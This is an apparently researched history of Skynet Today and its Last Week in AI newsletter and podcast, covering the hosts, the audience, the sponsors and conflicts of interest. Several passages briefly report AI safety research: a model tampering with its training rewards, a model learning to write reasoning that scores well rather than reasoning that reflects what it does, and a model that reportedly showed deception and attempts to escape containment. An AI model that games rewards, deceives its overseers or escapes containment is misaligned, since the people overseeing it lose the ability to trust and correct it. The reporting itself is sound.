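# From Skynet Today to Last Week in AI, a history of an AI news project

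## Skynet Today, a website against AI hype

Skynet Today is a website about artificial intelligence. Andrey Kurenkov launched it in April 2018, when he was a student at Stanford University, to correct sensational news stories about the technology. The site no longer publishes full-length articles, but its news digest grew into the Last Week in AI newsletter, and there is now a podcast with the same name. Both still come out under the Skynet Today label.

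Kurenkov earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, where Silvio Savarese and Jeannette Bohg advised his work on robotics and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial, error and reward. He finished in 2023 and joined Astrocade, a startup whose users make video games by describing them to an AI. He was its founding AI lead by the time of the Super Data Science Podcast's *How This Text-to-Video-Game AI Startup Hit 20M Users* (2026). He has always worked on the news project on the side, and he was already writing about AI before Stanford. He wanted to learn about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, so he wrote a 10,000-word history of it for his blog.

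The main dates are these:

- 2017: Kurenkov thinks of the name and starts work on the site.
- April 2018: Skynet Today goes online with a few stories. The first news digest follows in May.
- March 2020: Kurenkov starts the podcast, with his fellow Stanford doctoral student Sharon Zhou as its early co-host.
- Around the start of 2023: Jeremie Harris, of the AI policy company Gladstone AI, takes over from Zhou.
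- September 2026: the podcast reaches episode 256.

Everything up to 2023 comes from what Kurenkov told the host Jon Krohn from memory in the Super Data Science Podcast's *AGI Could Be Near* (2024). The last date comes from a podcast directory's entry for Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI*.

Arguments about AI in the news often use a few terms. AI hype means hopeful or fearful claims about AI that go beyond what anyone can show the technology to do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or people losing control of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects.

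### How the site began

Kurenkov recalled that AI was just becoming mainstream news in 2017, with splashy stories about OpenAI and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Some of the coverage annoyed him. He told Krohn, for example, that he thought Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had called AlphaGo "a sign of AGI coming or something", which made little technical sense to him. He wanted a site that would "dehype" AI for a broad readership, with short articles explaining what the mainstream press had not quite understood about a story.

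The Kissinger example does not fit the dates. *How the Enlightenment Ends* (Kissinger, 2018), which discusses AlphaGo, appeared in the June 2018 issue of The Atlantic. It was out by 16 May, when a blogger copied a passage from it, and the GovLab, a research centre at New York University, quoted Kissinger on its blog three days later. Skynet Today had launched in April, at least two weeks before 16 May, and Kurenkov had been working on it since the previous year. The April date comes from his recollection six years later, but for the essay to have come first, he would have to be wrong about the launch by weeks and about the planning by months.

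The story could still be right, because Kissinger may have voiced the same worry in public before he wrote the essay, which opens with a talk about a Go program that he had heard at a conference three years earlier. Showing this would take a dated remark from 2017, and Kurenkov, who was plainly guessing, named none. The story is also slightly off about what the worry was. In his passage on AlphaGo, Kissinger dwelt on moves that no human had conceived and asked whether people could learn them or whether they lay beyond the human brain, which is more a worry about human thought than a forecast of AGI.

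Kurenkov probably read the essay in the site's first weeks, saw it as a perfect example of what had been bothering him, and later remembered it as the cause. His broader claim, that the AI news of 2017 gave an informed reader plenty to be annoyed about, does not depend on Kissinger's essay. That year Facebook's AI lab developed a pair of chatbots that made up a shorthand for negotiating with each other, which was remarkable but not entirely unexpected. The Next Web's *The future of AI journalism is less hyperbole and smarter readers* (2020) describes how the press at large covered it as though Skynet had been born.

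Skynet is the computer system that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films, and Kurenkov's title made fun of that reflex. He came up with the name in 2017, using "Today" to make it sound like a newspaper. The name stuck, though he was "not too sure" about it. People might take the site for the opposite of what it was, and anyone who first saw the name in a list of search results would have had good reason to.

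### Two publications at once

Skynet Today carried editorials, which treated a topic in AI at some length; reviews, which examined a story already in the news from a technical point of view; and digests, which summarised recent news. One title called Boston Dynamics' robots "impressive, but far from the Terminator", and another offered "a closer look" at reports that Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition software, had mistaken members of Congress for criminals. The project's statement of purpose, on the Last Week in AI site, is blander, promising accessible and informed coverage and a platform for people with expertise in AI.

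This approach assumes that readers who know more are harder to mislead. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype in the research community, likewise describes better technical literacy as perhaps the most useful tool against hype. According to the paper, the press and the public spread hype as well as consume it, so a site that taught both would be working against hype in two of the groups that spread it.

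Kurenkov was also working on a second publication for a different readership. A group of students and researchers at the Stanford AI Lab founded The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research, in 2017. Kurenkov's biography lists him as a co-founder, though by his own account he joined after the project had begun. A team of undergraduates had invited him to write an article, and when the launch kept slipping, he joined them to help get the magazine published. About ten people were involved by then. He remembers the magazine appearing in May 2018, a month after Skynet Today, and the earliest articles in its archive are dated 1 May, but The Gradient's fundraising page gives the launch month as April.

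The Gradient was for conversation within the field. Its first articles included one on attacks against speech-recognition systems and another on capturing structure in relational data, topics unlikely to interest a casual newspaper reader. Kurenkov edited articles there by people from across the AI community, and used Skynet Today to explain AI topics and recent news to everyone else. Both publications were responding to much the same problem. The Gradient's *A Note from the Editors* complained that reporting on AI kept falling back on "science-fiction tropes and sensationalism", and offered to ground the discussion in technical facts.

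### Advice to journalists

Most of the site's articles dealt with a single story or topic, but Kurenkov's *AI Coverage Best Practices, According to AI Researchers* addressed the habits that produce bad stories. He ranked tabloids and clickbait outlets lowest, for portrayals closer to science fiction than to reality, and specialist reporters such as Cade Metz of The New York Times and Tom Simonite of Wired highest. Even responsible journalists, he wrote, can unintentionally pass on subtle misconceptions through wording, imagery and analogy. For example, a picture of a humanoid robot above a story on loan-scoring software will mislead readers even if every sentence in the story is accurate.

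The phrase "According to AI Researchers" slightly overstates the basis for the list. Kurenkov drew it partly from his own observations and partly from those of colleagues he surveyed online and at the Stanford AI Lab. The list is therefore expert advice from in and around one laboratory, and a poor guide to what the field as a whole thinks. He acknowledged another weakness, that researchers have a stake in how the press portrays them, and admitted that they do not always follow these principles themselves.

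Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later gave similar advice in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, based on their analysis of more than 50 articles from major publications. They too objected to pictures of robots and to wording that credits software with agency, but they objected equally to reporters repeating company publicity and playing down a tool's limitations. Under Aspen Digital's even more prescriptive rubric (2026), reporters should name the people who build or use a system and prefer verbs like "generates" to "believes".

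The wrong verbs may do less harm than Kurenkov feared. Digital Journal reported on a study of mental verbs in AI news, which found that human-like language was both rarer and more nuanced than many people assume. The verb in "AI needs to be trained" could suggest a mind, but no reader will infer one from that sentence, whereas "AI needs to understand the real world" hints at human reasoning. The advice about wording therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Editors have to judge what a phrase implies in its context, which they can't do with a list of banned words.

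### A forecast about jobs

Skynet Today's *Job loss due to AI* challenged a much larger fear, that AI would steadily take over large parts of the workforce and bring mass unemployment and social unrest. People who held this view liked to cite 47%, the share of US jobs at risk of automation according to a 2013 Oxford study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Introducing Frey on the Super Data Science Podcast in 2025, Krohn remarked that statistics on how much of a job AI will automate still almost always lead back to that paper.

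The estimate concerns which jobs computers could in principle take over. The number of people put out of work could be very different, since employers have to find the machines worth buying and new kinds of work appear in the meantime. Headlines of the period ignored this difference, including one quoted by the Skynet Today writers that told millennials AI was coming for their jobs.

After reviewing the history and recent studies, they argued that AI's near-term effect on jobs would "most likely" not be significantly more disruptive than that of earlier automation. New jobs would probably outnumber those lost, but the gains and losses would fall unevenly across countries, sectors and income levels, so they wanted governments to introduce labour policies early to help workers move. An evidence synthesis from the Royal Society similarly found that neither the end of work nor business as usual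 was likely.

The forecast held up well enough for the period it covered. The writers were considering AlphaGo, IBM's Watson and self-driving cars, none of which led to mass unemployment. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is patchy and concerns a different technology, systems that write text and code. In 2025 Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported a 20% fall in demand for software work, which supports the point about uneven effects, but cautioned that much of the available data consists of predictions rather than descriptions of the present. The alarming figures in the same article are predictions. The World Economic Forum predicted that 92 million jobs would be destroyed by 2030, not counting new jobs, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that up to half of white-collar work would be gone within one to five years. Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather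 of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, found forecasters no closer to agreement. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton still expected mass unemployment, though he admitted that nobody knows what the world will look like in ten years, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected changed jobs and a four-day week. None of this refutes what Skynet Today's writers said about their near future, but that period is over. Whether new jobs will outnumber lost ones under the present systems is an open question, and an article from the age of AlphaGo is weak evidence either way.

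The call for labour policy has held up better than the forecast. Lee, Holzer and colleagues (2025) devoted whole chapters of their report on AI and the workforce to training, the safety net, and help for particular places and industries. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, have since sorted the proposals into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" that strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" that rethink the role of paid work. They titled their introduction "From no policy ideas to many", which suggests that few governments had taken the earlier advice.

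### The risk of reassurance

Readers who see a site like this debunk one exaggerated fear after another may conclude that fears about AI are silly in general, and dismiss the sound ones too. The name Skynet Today adds to this risk because its joke depends on an AI takeover being ridiculous.

The articles are a fair answer to the concern that they breed complacency, at least about present and near-term harms. The piece on jobs predicted less disruption than the headlines did, but it also called for governments to respond. The site's list of recent articles included the Boston Dynamics piece, one on face recognition and another on how the United States, China and Canada were approaching governance, fairness and safety. Kurenkov wanted journalists to be accurate, which rules out false comfort as well as hype. The editors of The Gradient made the stronger claim that "real and pressing issues"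 were going unreported while the press inflated imagined ones. A scholar of what she calls "AI panic", whose work Nieman Lab described, similarly argues that stories about possible extinction draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and the environmental harm caused by computing.

Hopeful exaggeration also needed correcting, and it was more common than the fearful kind. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of the British press by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues. They tied nearly 60% of articles on AI to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and found that 33% of sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. Skynet Today did challenge some hopeful claims, running a piece titled "The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet".

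Existential risk is harder. Anyone who says that fear of extinction distracts from real problems assumes that extinction is not one of them, and a reader who disagrees will find the objection confirmed. "Far from the Terminator" described the robots of the day, and the forecast about jobs covered the near future. Both can be true even if a later system is dangerous. A careful reader will notice those limits, but the site was for people whom headlines could mislead, and they are the most likely to miss them. Much also depends on how far off one thinks AGI is. Kurenkov thought it was distant when he started the site, but by 2024 he was telling Krohn that it might be only a few years away.

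## The newsletter and the podcast

By July 2024, when Kurenkov told Krohn this, the newsletter and the podcast were almost all that was left of Skynet Today.

### How the digest outlived the website

The first digest came out in May 2018 under another name, which Kurenkov did not give when he told the story on the Super Data Science Podcast. For a while it appeared every two weeks, and he and his colleagues needed time to learn how to make it "without it being a ton of work". The issue numbers fit his account. The digest had reached issue 136 by early October 2021, but would have reached about issue 177 if it had been weekly from the start. About a year and a half of fortnightly issues would explain the gap.

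The digests first appeared on the Skynet Today website. The notes to one Skynet Today podcast episode link to the eighty-ninth digest there, which dates from about November 2020, counting back weekly from later issues. By October 2021 the digest was on Substack, a service for publishing free and paid newsletters. The archive list for 2021, Last Week in AI's *Sitemap*, goes back to the start of January, but Substack lets writers import old posts, so the move could have come at any time between those two dates. From about July 2021, the issues in that list are numbered and titled Last Week in AI.

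The newsletter had 2,500 subscribers when its three writers, Kurenkov, Jacky Liang (a doctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University) and Daniel Bashir (an AI researcher at Harvey Mudd College), announced a paid version. *An Exciting Announcement from Last Week in AI* set the price at $5 a month or $50 a year, or $250 a year for a "Founding Member". The news would stay free. Paying readers would get weekly op-eds, early access to news briefs and the chance to request topics, and their money would make broader and deeper coverage financially sustainable. The post has no date, but in the archive it comes just before a podcast episode that Skynet Today published on 8 October 2021.

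They almost managed an op-ed a week. The archive lists ten editorials in the roughly twelve weeks between the announcement and the end of December, with titles that would have suited the old website, such as "Why we don't have Robot Butlers yet" and "The Inherent Limitations of GPT-3". The free digest added a lot of work. In *AI News in 2021*, Kurenkov (2021) put the number of articles in the newsletter that year at about 1,250, or 24 a week.

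"It turns out doing all this is a lot", he told Krohn. He and his colleagues eventually wound down the articles, but he didn't say when. If he was counting the newsletter's editorials, this happened after December 2021, though the website's own articles may have stopped earlier. The newsletter's Last Week in AI page still offers "occasional articles, interviews, and more" alongside the weekly summaries.

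In 2026 the newsletter nearly stopped too, for much the same reason. Last Week in AI sent out issue 339 on 23 March, and issue 343 covers events of 5 September, which makes four issues in about 24 weeks. In a note to subscribers that summer, Kurenkov apologized for a "silent pause", which he blamed on work having become "a bit too overwhelming", and paused paid subscriptions until he could post consistently again (Last Week in AI, 2026). When he ran short of time, he cut back on the newsletter but kept up the podcast, recording 18 episodes with his co-host from late March to early September.

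### From Zhou to Harris

Kurenkov and Sharon Zhou released their first episode on 12 March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In Skynet Today's *Hello World, Surveillance, and New Research Practices* (2020), they discussed the mass deployment of facial recognition and responsible AI research. The notes included a promise that the hosts would improve.

They soon made several kinds of episode at once. Between 18 June and 18 July 2020, the Last Week in AI feed added ten recordings: four discussions between Kurenkov and Zhou, four Sunday news roundups, an interview with Tim Hwang of Georgetown University about competition in AI, and a chat among founders of The Gradient. The roundups, such as Skynet Today's *Police Surveillance, Productivity, and Calls for Regulation and Cooperation*, had "Mini Episode" in their titles. By about November, the hosts were including a summary of about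 four minutes in the main episode and then discussing the stories, which is close to the present format.

The podcast was then called Let's Talk AI. It later took the newsletter's name, though it is unclear when. Episodes start to appear in the newsletter's archive in about August 2021, which would have been a natural time to settle on one name. In June 2024, when the show was on episode 170, a directory page for Last Week in AI still had "Lets Talk AI" in its web address.

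Jeremie Harris first worked with the show well before he joined it. On 21 July 2021 Skynet Today released a 43-minute joint episode with the Towards Data Science podcast, which Harris hosted. He was then known as a co-founder of SharpestMinds, a mentoring startup for data scientists. The episode covered the year's AI news so far, including an image generator that could draw an armchair shaped like an avocado, a false arrest in New Jersey that drew attention to facial-recognition tools, and a "new" Nirvana song that software had composed 27 years after Kurt Cobain's death. Three years later Kurenkov said that they had met "maybe when he co-hosted or we interviewed him", probably referring to this episode.

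Zhou left because she had become too busy with a startup. Kurenkov invited Harris to replace her, and Harris became the regular co-host around the start of 2023. Harris works on policy, and Kurenkov usually lets him talk about it for five minutes or so. Krohn found Harris unusually knowledgeable about chips and guessed that his background in physics explained it.

### Making an episode

In 2024 Kurenkov described a typical episode as covering about 30 stories in about two hours. He and Harris go through them in sections: tools and apps, business, open-source projects, research, policy and safety, and finally synthetic media and art. The episode notes give a timestamp for each story, so listeners can go straight to the ones that interest them. Kurenkov edits every episode.

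Recent episodes have been shorter, with fewer stories. Skynet Today gives the lengths of 17 episodes between 229 and 256, either on the newsletter's site or in its own directory entry. They averaged about an hour and forty minutes, and only two reached two hours. The notes to episodes 252 to 256 list 12 to 21 items each. Some items combine several articles, so the number of stories is higher, but the hosts now seem to give each subject more time than "30 in two hours" would allow.

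The newsletter is ordered differently from the podcast. Issue 343 of Last Week in AI opens with four long reports under "Top News", followed by 22 items grouped by section, most of them one or two sentences long. Krohn suggested that the podcast also open with headlines, since the week's biggest story might belong to the last section and not everyone listens to the end. Kurenkov said he had never thought of it. He had assumed that listeners come for different things, some for research and others for business.

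He has since moved partly in that direction. Recent episodes begin with a short preview of the news. In August 2026, after a run of stories about AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers, the hosts put policy and safety first. They returned to the usual order in the next episode.

Some of the podcast's weaknesses come from relying on one editor with a full-time job. Kurenkov recorded episode 238 on 18 March 2026 and put it on Substack two weeks later. He was travelling when the next episode was due and failed to upload it, and the Skynet Today notes warn that its news is "pretty out of date". Episode 250 was late because the release "somehow didn't save". Even a prompt episode can miss major news. The hosts recorded episode 256 on 3 September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and had to leave the model for the next episode, while the newsletter led with it.

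### How weekly is it?

The name promises an episode a week. Recording dates give the real rate:

| From | To | Further episodes | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| #219, 8 August 2025 | #229, 19 December 2025 | 10 | 19 |
| #229, 19 December 2025 | #236, 6 March 2026 | 7 | 11 |
| #236, 6 March 2026 | #246, 22 May 2026 | 10 | 11 |
| #246, 22 May 2026 | #256, 3 September 2026 | 10 | 15 |

That is 37 further episodes in 56 weeks, or about two every three weeks. The show was almost weekly in the spring of 2026 but closer to fortnightly in the autumn of 2025, when Harris was away for at least part of the time. Michelle Lee sat in for him on the episode that Last Week in AI (2025) dates to 19 September and again in late November, with another guest in October. The hosts titled the 5 December episode "Jeremie is back".

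They sometimes skip a week because little has happened. In the episode *GPT 5, Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Open Source, Astrocade*, Harris said the previous week had felt like "a real nothing burger", which was one reason they had not recorded. Several large releases then arrived together. There was another gap in September 2026, when episode 256 was still the newest on the 22nd, nearly three weeks after its recording.

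Listeners who want to keep up miss little when the podcast skips a week, as long as the next episode covers the backlog. A late episode is a bigger problem because the hosts may be speculating about something that has already happened. Krohn, a devoted listener, said he skipped their guesses about an Apple conference because it was over by the time he heard them.

### The audience

Kurenkov said the podcast had one or two thousand listeners from 2020 to the end of 2022. In July 2024 Krohn said it had about 20,000 an episode, and Kurenkov agreed, adding that the number varied. Krohn also guessed that the newsletter had "something like 30, 40,000 subscribers", which Kurenkov did not dispute.

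These are round numbers from a friendly conversation. Krohn called Last Week in AI his favourite podcast and has filled in as a guest host, for example on episode 186. He had also advertised his own podcast on the show for six months, so he had reason to find out how many people were listening. His estimate for the podcast is therefore more credible than the one for the newsletter. Neither host gave newer figures, and the audience may have changed a good deal since 2024.

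Kurenkov credits the growth to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. He said the audience "just shot up" at the start of 2023, without any advertising, because many more people needed to keep up with AI. But Harris joined as co-host at almost exactly the same time, so the listening figures can't show whether ChatGPT attracted the new listeners, Harris did, or ChatGPT attracted them and Harris kept them.

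The newsletter's growth weakly suggests that ChatGPT was the main cause of the podcast's growth. The newsletter had no change of co-host, yet if Krohn's guess is right, it grew by a factor of 12 to 16 between October 2021 and July 2024, compared with 10 to 20 for the podcast. The evidence is weak because the hosts recommend the newsletter on the podcast and the newsletter's starting figure is more than a year older than the podcast's.

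### Money and outside interests

Kurenkov calls the podcast "a bit of a side project", with no media company behind it and "pretty much just me and Jeremie" doing the work. It earns money from sponsors and, until the pause in 2026, also earned it from paid subscriptions. He has not published how much either has brought in.

Krohn's podcast sponsored episode 139 of Last Week in AI. By the summer of 2026 the show had four sponsors: Box and Notion, which sell office software, the conference organiser ODSC AI, and the meal-delivery company Factor. The newsletter also had an advertisement from Langfuse, whose software tracks what AI agents do. The show set out to reduce hype, but it now depends partly on companies, most of which benefit when more people take an interest in AI. There is no sign that these companies buy coverage, and none of the four podcast sponsors appears in the story lists for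 episodes 252 to 256.

Kurenkov's job is a closer conflict of interest. Before he finished his doctorate, he joined Astrocade, which his former labmate Amir Sadeghian had started. In 2024 he described his work there as mostly turning a player's request into something the game can use. If a player types a request for a pink dragon that shoots fire, his part of the system interprets the request and creates a dragon with the right properties, using different AI models for different parts of the job. He also fixed bugs in the game engine and helped decide what the product should do.

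Astrocade builds on other companies' models, both open and closed, and Nvidia has invested in it. Kurenkov therefore reviews products that his employer might buy and reports on one of its backers. Episode 253, for example, covered Nvidia's partnership with the AI company Safe Superintelligence, and episode 256 covered Nvidia's sales forecast. The job also teaches him things that a full-time reporter might not know. When Last Week in AI's *Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-codex, Seedance 2.0, GLM-5* touched on the audio company ElevenLabs, he could draw on Astrocade's use of its software for sound and music.

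He is open about where he works, telling listeners in one introduction on Skynet Today's podcast that he studied AI in graduate school and "now work[s] at the startup Astrocade". He does not mention that Nvidia has invested in the company, which a new listener would have no reason to suspect. His self-interest is clearest in the title of episode 219, which lists Astrocade alongside GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, two of the major model releases of August 2025. Astrocade, a small games startup, would probably not have been in the title if he had worked elsewhere.

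## How the podcast covers risk

Harris's outside work has more to do with the podcast's subject than Kurenkov's does. His company advises the US government on the dangers of AI, and the podcast discusses AI policy and safety in almost every episode. According to the episode notes, Kurenkov and Zhou covered harm from AI from the start, before Harris joined. After he joined, the changes were mostly in the kind of risk the show covers and how technical the coverage is.

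### Harris and Gladstone AI

Harris came to policy from physics and data science. He and his brother Edouard took an AI company, presumably SharpestMinds, through the startup incubator Y Combinator when Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, ran it, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that conversations with friends at OpenAI convinced them in 2020 to work on AI and national security. They founded Gladstone AI with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, and started briefing the US government in 2021.

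The brothers told TIME that officials at the early briefings often agreed that the risks were significant, but said that dealing with them was another team's job. In late 2021 they found a State Department bureau that did have that job, the one that handles the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the bureau asked for bids for a report on AI, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Harris was already working for the State Department when he became the podcast's co-host a few months later.

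Gladstone published the report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) had consulted more than 200 people over thirteen months, and they warned that people could turn advanced AI into a weapon and that its developers could lose control of it. They wanted the government to start with temporary safeguards and export controls, then create a regulator with the power to license advanced AI, and finally write the rules into international law. To measure the margin of safety, they proposed a "breakout timeline", which is how long someone starting from scratch would need to train a system that matched the best existing one. Their example rules aimed to keep a newcomer 18 months away from a model like GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions.

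The full 247-page document contained more drastic proposals. According to TIME, it called on Congress to outlaw training any model with more than a set amount of computing power, possibly just above the level used for GPT-4. It also urged the authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with prison as a possible penalty.

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit on training. He also wondered whether a ban on publishing weights would just send open-source developers to Europe. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was less critical. He saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). The State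 Department did not endorse the plan, and according to the first page, the views are the authors' own.

Allen was right about the limit. In May 2026 the podcast was covering an agreement by Google, Microsoft and xAI to let the government review their new models, which is far less strict than a ban. A limit fixed just above GPT-4 would have blocked most of the major models the show has covered since, although the proposal called for the regulator to raise it as evidence of safety accumulated.

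Gladstone's 2025 report was more about espionage than regulation. Harris and Harris asked how the United States could run a government-backed project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task, without China stealing or sabotaging it. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured data centres with former special forces operators. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI labs. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that one attack they described would cost as little as $20,000 and could shut down a $2 billion data centre for at least six months.

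OpenAI replied that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Allen was more sympathetic this time. He told Perrigo that China's intelligence services were far more capable than the criminal gangs that had already hacked the chip company Nvidia. So the general warning is plausible, but the most striking claims are hard to check, because many come from unnamed insiders and the public version leaves out the details of the attacks.

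Harris's priorities had also shifted. The 2024 plan was meant to slow the race between AI companies, while the 2025 report accepted an "imperative for speed" because China was racing too. He worried in both about losing control of AI, and he raised that worry again in February 2026, along with the fragile coordination between the United States and China, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon*.

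### Risk stories before and after 2023

The table sorts the main risk stories from seven episodes into four kinds. Times are for the policy and safety section, except for the December 2021 episode, which had no sections, so its time covers the three risk stories. The seven hand-picked episodes can illustrate a change but are not a representative sample of the show.

| Episode | Present harms | Misuse | Loss of control | Law and geopolitics | Time (share of episode) |
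|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2020 | Facial recognition; responsible research | – | – | – | – |
| 10 December 2020 | Timnit Gebru's departure from Google | – | – | Unions bargaining over AI | – |
| 4 June 2021 | – | A reported killer drone | – | – | – |
| About December 2021 | Biased algorithms; Gebru's new research centre | – | – | US refusal to ban "killer robots" | 9 min (35%) |
| 24 March 2024 | – | Removing dangerous knowledge from models | Tests for dangerous abilities; scientists' "red lines" | Gladstone's action plan; a French fine for Google; a Tennessee law on deepfakes | 24 min (24%) |
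| 29 April 2026 | AI errors in documents; teenagers dating chatbots | – | Sabotage of safety research; a method for reading models' inner workings | Copying of American models; a US agency's lack of access to a new model | 25 min (23%) |
| 13 May 2026 | Alerts about users at risk of self-harm | – | Five items on AI safety research and automated AI research | – | 30 min (27%) |

Some stories could go in more than one column. A drone that picks its own targets, for example, is both a weapon and a machine that people no longer fully control.

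Many early episodes covered harms that AI was already causing. Much of the title and story list of one 23-minute episode concerned Gebru, a researcher who said Google had fired her over a paper on bias in AI. In the preceding months, Skynet Today had released episodes on biased exam monitoring, police use of facial recognition and a bot that made fake nude pictures. The hosts also covered policy, including a 52-minute interview in October 2020 about measurement in AI policy. A member of OpenAI's safety team came on the following month, but he discussed how models improve as they grow.

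When a story did sound like science fiction, the hosts were wary. Skynet Today listed a June 2021 episode as "a Killer Drone?!" and the next week's as "Killer Robots (?)".

The early episode with full timings spent a larger share of its time on risk than any later episode in the table. In the outline from Last Week in AI, the items on bias, Gebru's research centre and killer robots take up almost nine of the 25 minutes before the sign-off. The hosts now spend about three times as long on policy and safety, but the episodes are more than four times as long.

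The "Policy & Safety" section may be older than Harris's time on the show. Last Week in AI's *#99* (June 2022) lists its stories without headings. One of the four subjects in its title was ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, and the other three were about drones and robots. By July 2023, "Policy & Safety" was a regular section of the podcast. Harris joined about halfway between those dates, so he may have prompted the section, but Kurenkov could also have added it shortly before he joined. Kurenkov had already tried headings. Notes from Last Week in AI that seem to date from about September 2021 put stories about a Roomba and a Boston Dynamics robot under "Fun".

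### When Harris is away

The change in subject might have happened without Harris. ChatGPT came out just before he joined, and governments and AI companies were soon saying much more about advanced AI, so any news podcast would have covered it more. The weeks when a guest replaced him are a rough test of this, because Kurenkov kept the same format and the news was from the same period.

The policy and safety section averaged 20 minutes, or 18% of the running time, in nine episodes from June to September 2024 that list Harris as a host. It averaged under 12 minutes, or 12%, in three episodes with guest hosts between May and August, excluding a long interview with Kurenkov at the end of one. Three episodes is a small sample, and in one of them the section lasted only four minutes. In episode 177, with Krohn as the guest, the section lasted 17 minutes, close to the usual length.

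The stories differ more clearly than the times. In seven of the nine episodes with Harris, the section included technical research on AI models. One example is a seven-minute discussion of a study on whether language models learn to tamper with the rewards used to train them (Last Week in AI, 2024). None of the three guest episodes had a research paper in that section. In Krohn's episode, it covered the European Union's AI law, open-source policy, chip smuggling, a competition inquiry and a deepfake of Kamala Harris (Last Week in AI, 2024). The section therefore still covers law and geopolitics when Harris is away, but it loses much of the safety research.

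The podcast also covers existential risk when Harris is absent. In July 2023, with Krohn as guest, the show spent ten minutes on an article about the chances of an AI apocalypse. The next episode in the notes from Last Week in AI (2023) spent 36 of its 111 minutes on policy and safety, including seven and a half on "The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk". The hosts were evidently willing to discuss articles that contradicted Harris's views.

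By 2026 the section could be very specialised. On 13 May, about 28 of its 30 minutes went to items such as how Anthropic trains its Claude models to behave ethically, and what happens when a company accidentally grades a model's written reasoning during training. Such grading matters because people read the reasoning to check what a model is doing, and a model graded on it may learn to write whatever scores well. A listener from 2020 would have recognised only the other item, on ChatGPT alerting a trusted contact when a user may be at risk of self-harm.

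### One safety story over six episodes

The show discusses risk more than the section's length suggests, because some of the biggest risk stories are also product news. On 8 April 2026 the hosts opened with 16 minutes on Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, under "Tools & Apps". According to Skynet Today's summary, Anthropic was holding back the model because it was much better at attacking computer systems on its own and could find previously unknown security flaws. The summary also mentions worrying results on virology, deception, and attempts to escape containment, so the story involves both misuse and loss of control.

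The written summary presents these findings as fact, although Anthropic was describing its own product. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned reporters against repeating companies' claims in this way. The hosts may have been more sceptical in the discussion, but the notes record no objection from them. The notes add that most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. This made the danger more pressing and Anthropic's claims harder to check, since nobody can safely publish the details of a flaw that attackers could still use.

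Two weeks later, in the 22 April episode, the hosts covered some outside evidence, a report that Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix 271 bugs in its Firefox browser. They also discussed reports that an unauthorised group had got access to the model, and that the National Security Agency was using it even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. A week later, news came that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had no access. By 13 May, according to the notes from Skynet Today, the testing organisation METR was finding Mythos hard to measure with its existing tests.

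All five episodes after the first had something on Mythos. A weekly show has an advantage over a single article here, because the hosts can return to a company's claims once other people have used the product. A listener who heard only the first episode would have had little except Anthropic's account.

### A co-host with clients in government

Harris discusses government policy on a news show while his company, Gladstone, advises the government. Gladstone benefits when officials worry about AI, and it has a stake in some of the remedies. For instance, the action plan recommended heavy spending on teaching officials about AI, and TIME described Gladstone as a company that runs technical briefings for government employees.

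The clearest conflict came in March 2024, when the podcast covered Gladstone's report. The hosts spent five and a half minutes on it, according to the show notes. The notes link to the TIME article under its original headline, which describes the report as "Government-Commissioned", and don't mention that Harris helped write it. He probably told listeners, since the article names him and he had nothing to gain by hiding his role. But anyone who read only the notes would have taken it for an ordinary news story.

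The show notes do hint at a link to Gladstone. Since at least February 2024, they have invited listeners to send questions to Gladstone's email address as well as the podcast's own. The notes from the summer of 2023, when the State Department contract was still running, listed only the podcast's address. A new listener still can't learn from an email address what Gladstone does, who pays it or which policies it has recommended.

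The podcast still has good reason to have Harris on. Few journalists have interviewed hundreds of lab employees, security experts and officials, and someone who has studied export controls for a client can explain why a new rule might fail. He may also hold his views for reasons unrelated to money. The brothers say they were alarmed about AI before they had a company that sold advice about it. If Harris skipped every policy story, listeners would lose his knowledge and, judging by the guest-host episodes, some of the coverage of safety research.

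Stating in the notes that Harris runs a company that advises the US government on AI security would deal with most of the problem. Listeners can check his explanation of a paper or a law by following the link in the notes. But when he argues for tighter export controls or more government oversight, they also need to know that his company has been paid to advise on both.

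## The hosts' debate on existential risk

Kurenkov started a website to correct scare stories about AI, and Harris runs a company that warns governments about its dangers. They sometimes disagree about those dangers on air, and on 29 August 2023 they devoted an episode, *AI and Existential Risk*, to the subject instead of covering the news. It lasted two hours and 16 minutes, over half an hour longer than the average recent episode.

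### An hour of preparation

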